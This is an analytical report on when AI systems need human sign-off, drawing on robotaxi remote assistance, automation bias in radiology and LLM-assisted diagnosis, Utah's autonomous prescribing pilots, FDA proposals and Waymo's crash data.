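In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that seven companies told it their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. Waymo said that its software can reject an assistant's suggestion, but the Austin car did not reject the one it received. This safeguard has a built-in weakness, because a car asks for help when its software is unsure, which is when the software is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

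Markey's office also raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or saw outdated images. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local licence. Their connections have an average delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 within the United States. But the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, and a quarter-second delay hardly matters when a car is standing still.

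The assistants' workload could matter more. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an average of 25 assistants would be busy at any moment. At three requests an hour, Waymo would need 75. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistants have enough time.

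### Automation bias in reading scans

Automation bias makes people less willing to disagree with a machine, and it can also stop them from noticing a problem. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

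| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors, notes that real products err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these ratings. The experiment also had no readings without AI, so the size of these effects is uncertain. If the radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by up to 40. If they would have rated 80% correctly, the right suggestions made almost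 no difference and the wrong ones lowered accuracy even more.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from a commercial AI product. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). This small change in gaze probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sensitivity, and some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it.

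The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore want vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding marks. That is difficult because lowering the threshold would add marks. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

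Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each group produced only 30 such readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

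Readers can have losses like these and still find more cancers overall. Suppose 70 women in a screening round have cancer and the AI marks the cancer in 60 of them. At the rates Taib and colleagues found, readers would detect about seven of the other ten cancers unaided but only four with the AI. They could make up for this by finding three more of the 60 marked cancers, an improvement of five percentage points.

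The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which the AI gave pathologists a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the AI's error. Those 12 readings are a tenth of the AI's errors, which suggests that pathologists using a good model may resist most of its mistakes.

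Some automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

Showing supervisors how a model reached its answer helps somewhat. In an experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, explanations cut the rate of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior radiologists still made biased decisions in about one in six manipulated cases.

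### Advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark that software has made on a scan by looking at that spot. Checking a full diagnosis written in fluent prose by a language model is harder, because it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. If all the harm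 came from the three altered cases, the group scored about 23 points lower on those cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

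Doctors mostly abandoned correct answers when they thought a source supported the model. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors' own judgements defined the two groups. Doctors who were already unsure of their answer may have been more likely to see support in a source, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

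Warnings aimed at particular answers may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined assessments from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. This method depends on the other models not making the same errors as the first. The researchers had planted the errors in this trial, which probably made them easier for the other models to detect than errors that all the models tend to make.

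### Loss of skill

A supervisor also needs enough skill to notice that a machine is wrong, and may lose that skill by relying on the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software marks possible adenomas on the video as the doctor works.

As Sánchez recounts, Budzyń and co-authors examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in procedures still done without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

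But the study was observational. Nobody assigned centres or patients at random, and no group of doctors continued to work without AI for comparison. The season, the patients or the workload may have changed. Once AI was available, the patients whom doctors examined without it may also have differed from those they examined before. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

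Even if the effect is real, the doctors may have grown used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when it was unavailable, rather than lost any ability. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. Three months of data are not enough to show which occurred.

Patients can still be better off overall when unaided detection falls. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose a clinic's rate was 28% before AI, and is now 38% with AI and 22% without. The clinic detects adenomas in a larger share of patients than before if it uses AI in more than three-eighths of its procedures. Patients it examines without AI, for example because the software is down, are worse off than before.

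### Watching a car that drives well

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision is hard. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour when very little happens. They also get out of practice at the task, yet must take over in situations too difficult for the machine.

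A more reliable system can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose a car makes one potentially fatal error a year and its driver catches 90% of them, which leaves one crash every ten years. An update halves the number of errors, but the driver relaxes and catches only 60%, so there is one crash every five years. If the update had instead removed 90% of the errors, the driver would have been safer than before even if they caught only half of the rest.

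Drivers also have very little time to react. A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet a second. A driver who trusts the car has to notice a hazard and then decide that the car won't deal with it, a step that someone driving unaided doesn't need. In Tempe, Uber's operator looked up only about a second before the crash.

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it reported that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Those drivers had time to react, so they most likely failed to notice the hazard. Crash records alone cannot show how many other errors drivers caught, so these figures do not measure how well people supervise in general.

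In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while Autopilot was on. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the system from braking. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

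The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Markey's office makes a similar complaint about the name "Full Self-Driving". The name may affect how closely people watch the software.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. In March 2026, it upgraded a separate investigation into the system's performance in glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can demand a recall. As part of that analysis, NHTSA is examining whether the system detects when its cameras' visibility is poor and warns the driver in time. Without a warning, an attentive driver who sees the fog may have no way of knowing that the software is failing to cope with it.

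### Dividing the work

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people alone did better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to take its advice.

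Doctors who use language models for diagnosis often do not clearly outperform the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial summarized by *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three doctors each reviewed, while the doctors who could consult it scored 82.6% over all their questions. These are written cases, for which somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, so they leave out much of what doctors contribute.

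Breast screening offers the best evidence that radiologists and AI can usefully divide work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, with the AI's marks available to them. According to Sánchez, radiologists working this way found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The radiologists therefore did better overall with AI, despite any automation bias. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so its results don't establish whether the combination is also better than AI alone.

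AI can also work as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had judged it normal. Three readers did better than the usual two. This arrangement saves no reading time, but it prevents the loss that Taib and colleagues measured. In the example of 70 cancers, the radiologists would still find about seven of the ten that the AI missed, because they would not have seen its result.

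A cheaper option is to have the same person read first and then open the AI's output, as the radiologist Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* This should stop people from searching less carefully, but it does not stop them from giving up a correct answer. The doctors in Chanda's study all answered before they saw the model's advice, and they still abandoned 23 correct answers. Sending disagreements to another person, as ScreenTrustCAD did, makes it more likely that the first reader's correct answer is kept.

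A division of work between people and software that seems sensible on paper still needs a trial. Pesapane notes that older software for marking mammograms spread widely in the United States before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

Remote assistance could use a stricter rule for dangerous actions. A car waiting at a school bus, for example, would move only if both the software and the assistant concluded that the signals were off. Under that rule, the assistant's "No" in Austin would not have been enough to let the car move. The rule would cause delays, though these would usually be short at a school bus because the bus soon drives on. At a dark traffic light, the same rule could leave cars blocking the junction, as Waymo's requests for confirmation did during San Francisco's power failure.

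## When a system may act without human sign-off

Human checks take time and money, and the one in Austin turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Whether a decision needs sign-off depends on how much harm an error would do, who would be harmed and how much time there would be to correct the error.

### What an error costs

| | Recommender | Diagnostic model | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loss from an error | A few wasted minutes | A needless test or a delayed treatment | Delay, damage or injury |
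| Worst plausible loss | Harm to a vulnerable user over months | Death | Several deaths |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, by skipping the item | Sometimes, if a later test finds the disease | Damage yes, serious injury often not |
| Time to correct it | Seconds to months | Hours to years | Often a second or two |
| Who bears the loss | Users, and creators nobody hears | Patients | Passengers and people nearby |
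| Did they choose the risk? | Adult users partly, creators hardly | Sometimes, if someone asks them | Passengers yes, pedestrians no |

Decisions within one column can differ more from each other than the columns do. If a system misses a slow eye disease, doctors may still have a year to find it, whereas sepsis can kill within a day. A robotaxi can wait a minute for advice when it is parked at the kerb, but not when it is travelling at 40 mph.

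The last row matters because many people think imposing a risk on someone requires stronger evidence of safety than offering it to a volunteer. An adult who signs up for automated prescriptions gets convenience in return for the risk and can go back to a doctor. Pedestrians never agreed to driverless taxis, but they never agreed to human drivers either, so their lack of consent is a much weaker objection if the taxis turn out to be safer.

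### How likely a danger must be before a system acts

A system that suspects a disease or a hazard can act on a false alarm or ignore a real danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C_FP* the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C_FP* on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × *C_FN*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*

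If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the system should act when the probability of a real case is above 50%. If a miss is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Most of the resulting alarms may be false, but acting on them still does less harm overall. If one of 50 patients has the disease, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, treating everyone does 49 units of harm and treating no one does 50.

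The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, acting prevents the loss, and one alarm doesn't affect the next. The last condition often fails. Nurses who have answered 49 false alarms may ignore the fiftieth alarm, and a car that brakes hard for every 2% chance of a hazard will get hit from behind. Designers should count these effects as part of the harm of a false positive, which raises the threshold for acting.

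Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. A patient who dreads surgery may consider a false alarm worse than the hospital does, but a single threshold applies the same weights to every patient.

### When a human review is worth its cost

A low threshold can be right whether or not a person checks the result. Checking a decision before it takes effect pays when

*error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review*

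The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Recommendation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 1% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per error | $0.01 | $50,000 |
| Average saving per review | $0.0015 | $250 |
| Cost of a review | $1 | $20 |

The recommender is wrong 30 times as often as the diagnostic model, but reviewing its choices would cost more than 600 times what it saved. Reviewing the diagnoses saves more than 12 times what it costs, and would lose money only if the model made fewer than one error in 1,250 cases.

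This rule overstates the value of review because it ignores the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the reviewer in the example overturned 0.5% of the model's correct diagnoses, and each error cost the same $50,000, the loss would average about $248 per review and cancel nearly all of the benefit. The cost of a review should also include the harm from waiting for it, such as a patient running out of tablets.

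A human reviewer would catch almost none of a moving car's errors in time. At 40 mph, a car travels about 59 feet a second, or nearly 300 feet in the five seconds a remote assistant might take to look and answer. The possible loss is large enough to justify a very expensive review, but the car has to act before a reviewer could answer. Higher stakes therefore don't always call for more human approval, though people often assume they do.

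People therefore have to exercise judgement earlier, when they decide what the software must do, where it may drive and in what weather. The exceptions are decisions the car can safely postpone, such as whether to move off after stopping for a school bus. Slowing down can make some urgent decisions safe to postpone, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

### Referring the uncertain cases

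Some systems decide the clear cases themselves and refer the rest to a person, which researchers call abstention. A referral is worthwhile when it costs less than either acting or doing nothing would cost on average. Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000, a miss costs $50,000, and a specialist who is always right charges $200. The system should dismiss a case if the probability of disease is below 0.4%, treat it if the probability is above 80%, and refer it otherwise.

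Abstention can let a specialist catch most of a model's errors by reviewing only a fraction of its cases. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases it scores as least certain, referring those 200 cuts the error rate on the cases it decides alone from 5% to 1.25%. But this works only if the model tends to be less confident on the cases it gets wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, can be wrong with high confidence, and it will not refer those cases.

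Developers can add fixed rules, often called hard stops, that refer a patient based on a known fact, such as pregnancy, regardless of the model's score. Hard stops don't require the model to detect its own uncertainty, but they cover only the situations someone has listed.

A system that abstains also needs a safe state in which to wait and someone available to take the case, as San Francisco's power failure showed. Referrals cost money, so a company has a reason to make fewer of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's medical AI pilots, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals.

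### An eye test that needs no doctor to read it

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff without eye training photograph the patient's eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the images before the software makes a recommendation. The software checks that the images are good enough, then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

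Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, led the trial behind the authorisation. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had better images. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software could give a result for 96% of participants.

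A system that misses about one case in eight may still be fit to act alone, because the disease usually develops over years and next year's test offers another chance to find it. The same software may, however, miss the same signs again. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes are supposed to have regularly anyway, though many don't. Wolf and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an autonomous test at their clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination.

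The product is now called LumineticsCore, and competitors have received authorisation too. Use grew slowly at first, even though the test could legally work without a doctor. In a large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023, Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI tests of this kind, in a country with tens of millions of people with diabetes.

### Prescription refills in Utah

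IDx-DR recommends a next step, but software in Utah may soon prescribe drugs without a doctor's prior approval. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for up to a year at a time if the agency that regulates the field consents. The purpose is to gather evidence on whether those rules should change. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026.

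The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the software handles a refill request. The software checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a prescription database. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health, then either approves the refill or refers the patient to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service refused a reporter a normally eligible refill and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription, so the referral did no harm.

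A doctor approves each of the first 250 refills before it reaches a pharmacy. After that, the software issues refills without sign-off, and doctors review them later, first for the next 1,000 patients and then only 5% to 10% of refills a month.

The state has since tightened the first stage. The original count of 250 covered the whole list of more than 170 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban, so the software could have passed this stage mainly on vitamins and blood-pressure tablets. Each group of drugs now needs its own count of 250. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm but can also disturb it dangerously.

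A second company, Legion Health, uses software to renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that the company's doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 refills and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy trigger an immediate transfer to a clinician.

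### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah allowed software to choose a patient's first treatment as well. Users of Nolla Health's app scan their faces and complete a medical history. The software scores the severity of their acne and picks from eight approved skin treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). It may not prescribe pills, and it automatically excludes patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

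| Stage | Nolla prescriptions | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the pharmacy receives each one |
| 2 | Next 400 | Afterwards, once a week |
| 3 | All later ones | At least 10%, once a month |

The table follows TechSpot's account. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage with 500 patients and daily reviews, and a third with weekly reviews of a sample. Only the first stage requires sign-off. Later reviews can still help a patient whose skin is irritated, because the doctor can tell them to stop using the cream. A monthly sample of 10% protects few individual patients, since it misses nine errors in ten and finds the rest late. Its main use is to measure how often the software makes mistakes.

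If doctors found no serious error among 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 1,250 error-free refills, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. To show that the diagnostic model in the earlier example made fewer than one error in 1,250 cases, testers would need about 3,750 cases without an error.

For acne creams, 100 cases may be enough. If a bad choice of cream costs a patient $100 in irritation and wasted money, a $20 review that catches half the errors pays for itself only when more than 40% of prescriptions are wrong. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations. The greater danger is treating someone whom the hard stops should have excluded. The software relies partly on what patients report, and a doctor who reviews the same form may also miss a wrong answer.

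Agreement between doctors and software is also only a proxy for correct treatment. Automation bias can inflate it if the doctors see the software's choice before making their own. The state usually requires 95% agreement for new-treatment pilots, which is lower than what Nolla already reports, so the requirement that no hard stop may fail is probably harder to meet.

Utah's AI office is right in principle to be less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. It has so far excluded emergency care and unstable patients. A pilot must return to full human review after any severe adverse event.

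### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service was live. In a letter of 20 April, it argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and interactions and assess whether the drug still works. Otherwise patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

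The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued mainly that the service was already operating safely because a doctor still reviewed every refill. This is a good defence of the first stage, but the board objected to automated refills, which the software can issue by itself in every later stage. The state also pointed to the medical questions the software asks and to the checks planned for later stages. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposed pilots.

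The board describes how refills should ideally work, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Doctronic has an interest in saying so, but if this is right, software that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than current practice. Refusing a refill can also do harm, since a patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke. A system that refers every doubtful case to a doctor with no free appointments therefore isn't necessarily safe.

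After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic had classed its disagreements with doctors as at most "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

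In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill but that the company expected to automate fully soon. The results up to then therefore could not show how the software performs without a doctor's review. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations.

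### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

Utah can waive state rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may be a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

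In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not a draft rule. It would grade risk by how independently the software acts and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The levels of independence run from software that only informs, through software that directs a user's action or acts under a clinician's supervision, to software that acts alone.

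The grid is close to the reasoning behind the review rule. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) spells out the grid's weaker assumption, that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. This is true only if the overseers catch more errors than they introduce, and many do not.

Ordinary device tests are designed for a limited range of inputs and outputs. Generative models accept open-ended requests, give varying answers and may change after release, so nobody can test every exchange. The FDA is considering competence tests instead, modelled on how doctors qualify. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes two steps. The manufacturer would first test the finished device on standard sets of problems, covering its knowledge, safety and performance for different groups of patients. The manufacturer would then confirm that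 the device works with real patients and staff, which would not always require a new clinical trial. For example, the manufacturer could run the device silently alongside normal care and compare its decisions with the clinicians'.

An examination works for doctors partly because those who pass usually have other abilities it doesn't measure. Software can pass by using shortcuts, as GPT-5 partly did when given medical questions without their images. The second step therefore matters more for a device that will act alone.

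The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards. This would be reasonable for acne creams, since doctors could find and reverse most errors. It would be harder to justify where errors are fatal, because monitoring would mainly record deaths after they happened. Lenz notes that the agency has offered a similar trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it.

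Law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which software counts as a device, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October, and the firm says formal policy could take months or years. Some legal experts also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so state pilots like Utah's are testing autonomous care before a federal standard exists.

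### Whether recommendations are really low-stakes

Nobody proposes that a person approve each song or video before a recommender shows it. The usual justification is that a bad recommendation does almost no harm and the user can skip it. Adults also choose to use these services and can leave. Experiments that changed the feeds of thousands of adults found no measurable effect on their well-being.

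Very small losses can still add up. In the illustrative example, each recommendation loses 0.3 cents on average, so a service that makes ten billion recommendations a day would cost its users $30 million a day. Human sign-off still isn't justified, because reviewing every recommendation would cost $10 billion a day and save $15 million. The losses are large enough, however, to justify spending on the ranking system. A $1 million experiment that reduced them by 1% would pay for itself in four days.

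Adding up small losses in this way is open to a moral objection. A billion losses of one cent total $10 million, roughly what US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death, but many people would deny that any number of dull songs could be as bad as a death. Anyone who agrees should give less weight to the accumulated small losses and more to the users who are badly hurt.

Averages can hide harm to those users. If one recommendation in a billion contributed to an injury costing $100,000, the service would hurt ten people a day, but its average daily loss would rise only from $30 million to $31 million. Harm may also come from a sequence of recommendations rather than any single one. The European Commission's case against TikTok concerned hundreds of videos on one theme, each lawful on its own, so a reviewer who saw them one at a time might approve them all.

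Reviewing people's feeds could work better than reviewing items. If one in 1,000 accounts with warning signs were heading for a $100,000 harm, and a reviewer could prevent half of these harms, each review would save $50 on average and could easily be worth its cost. But employees would be studying what vulnerable people watch, a serious invasion of privacy. Blanket limits, such as turning off autoplay for all children at night, avoid that problem but also restrict users who were in no danger.

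The low-stakes argument is weakest for people who did not choose the risk or could not judge it. Children may not understand what a feed is designed to do, and musicians whose songs a service ranks low may have nowhere else to find an audience. A single recommendation may be low-stakes, but a change to the ranking objective affects every user and creator at once. Companies change the objective far less often than they recommend a video, so people can test and approve each change.

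## Measuring whether the benefits outweigh the new harms

As Merton's definition of a consequence implies, the harm from a system has to be judged against what would have happened without it. A robotaxi usually replaces a human driver, AI in breast screening replaces some of the radiologists' readings, and a new ranking replaces the previous one. A fair comparison also has to cover similar cases and count the same events. If a hospital gave its AI only the easy scans, the AI could look better than the doctors even if it was worse.

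### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

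The cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, luck could have played a part, but even if the cars' underlying rate would normally produce nine, that would still be a reduction of about 85%. People outside the cars also benefited, with seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 at the human rate, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

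The benchmark starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. For example, if human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is five injury crashes per million miles.

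Another correction accounts for crashes that are not reported to the police. By a federal estimate, these make up 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. The injury benchmark therefore multiplies the police figure by about 1.5. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfair to Waymo.

The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a robotaxi's crash rate.

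In a study Waymo cites, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% less frequent for its robotaxis than for human-driven cars in general and 90% less frequent than for recent human-driven models. The similar figures suggest that robotaxis being newer than most cars explains little of their advantage.

### An independent count

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although it publishes the data behind them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate estimate for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. They removed trivial crashes from the robotaxis' figures instead of adding unreported ones to the human figures. After reading reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about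 22% of them.

Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this figure is based on three crashes, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69.

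The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes. The San Francisco reduction may be smaller because the human figures cover a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the denser city.

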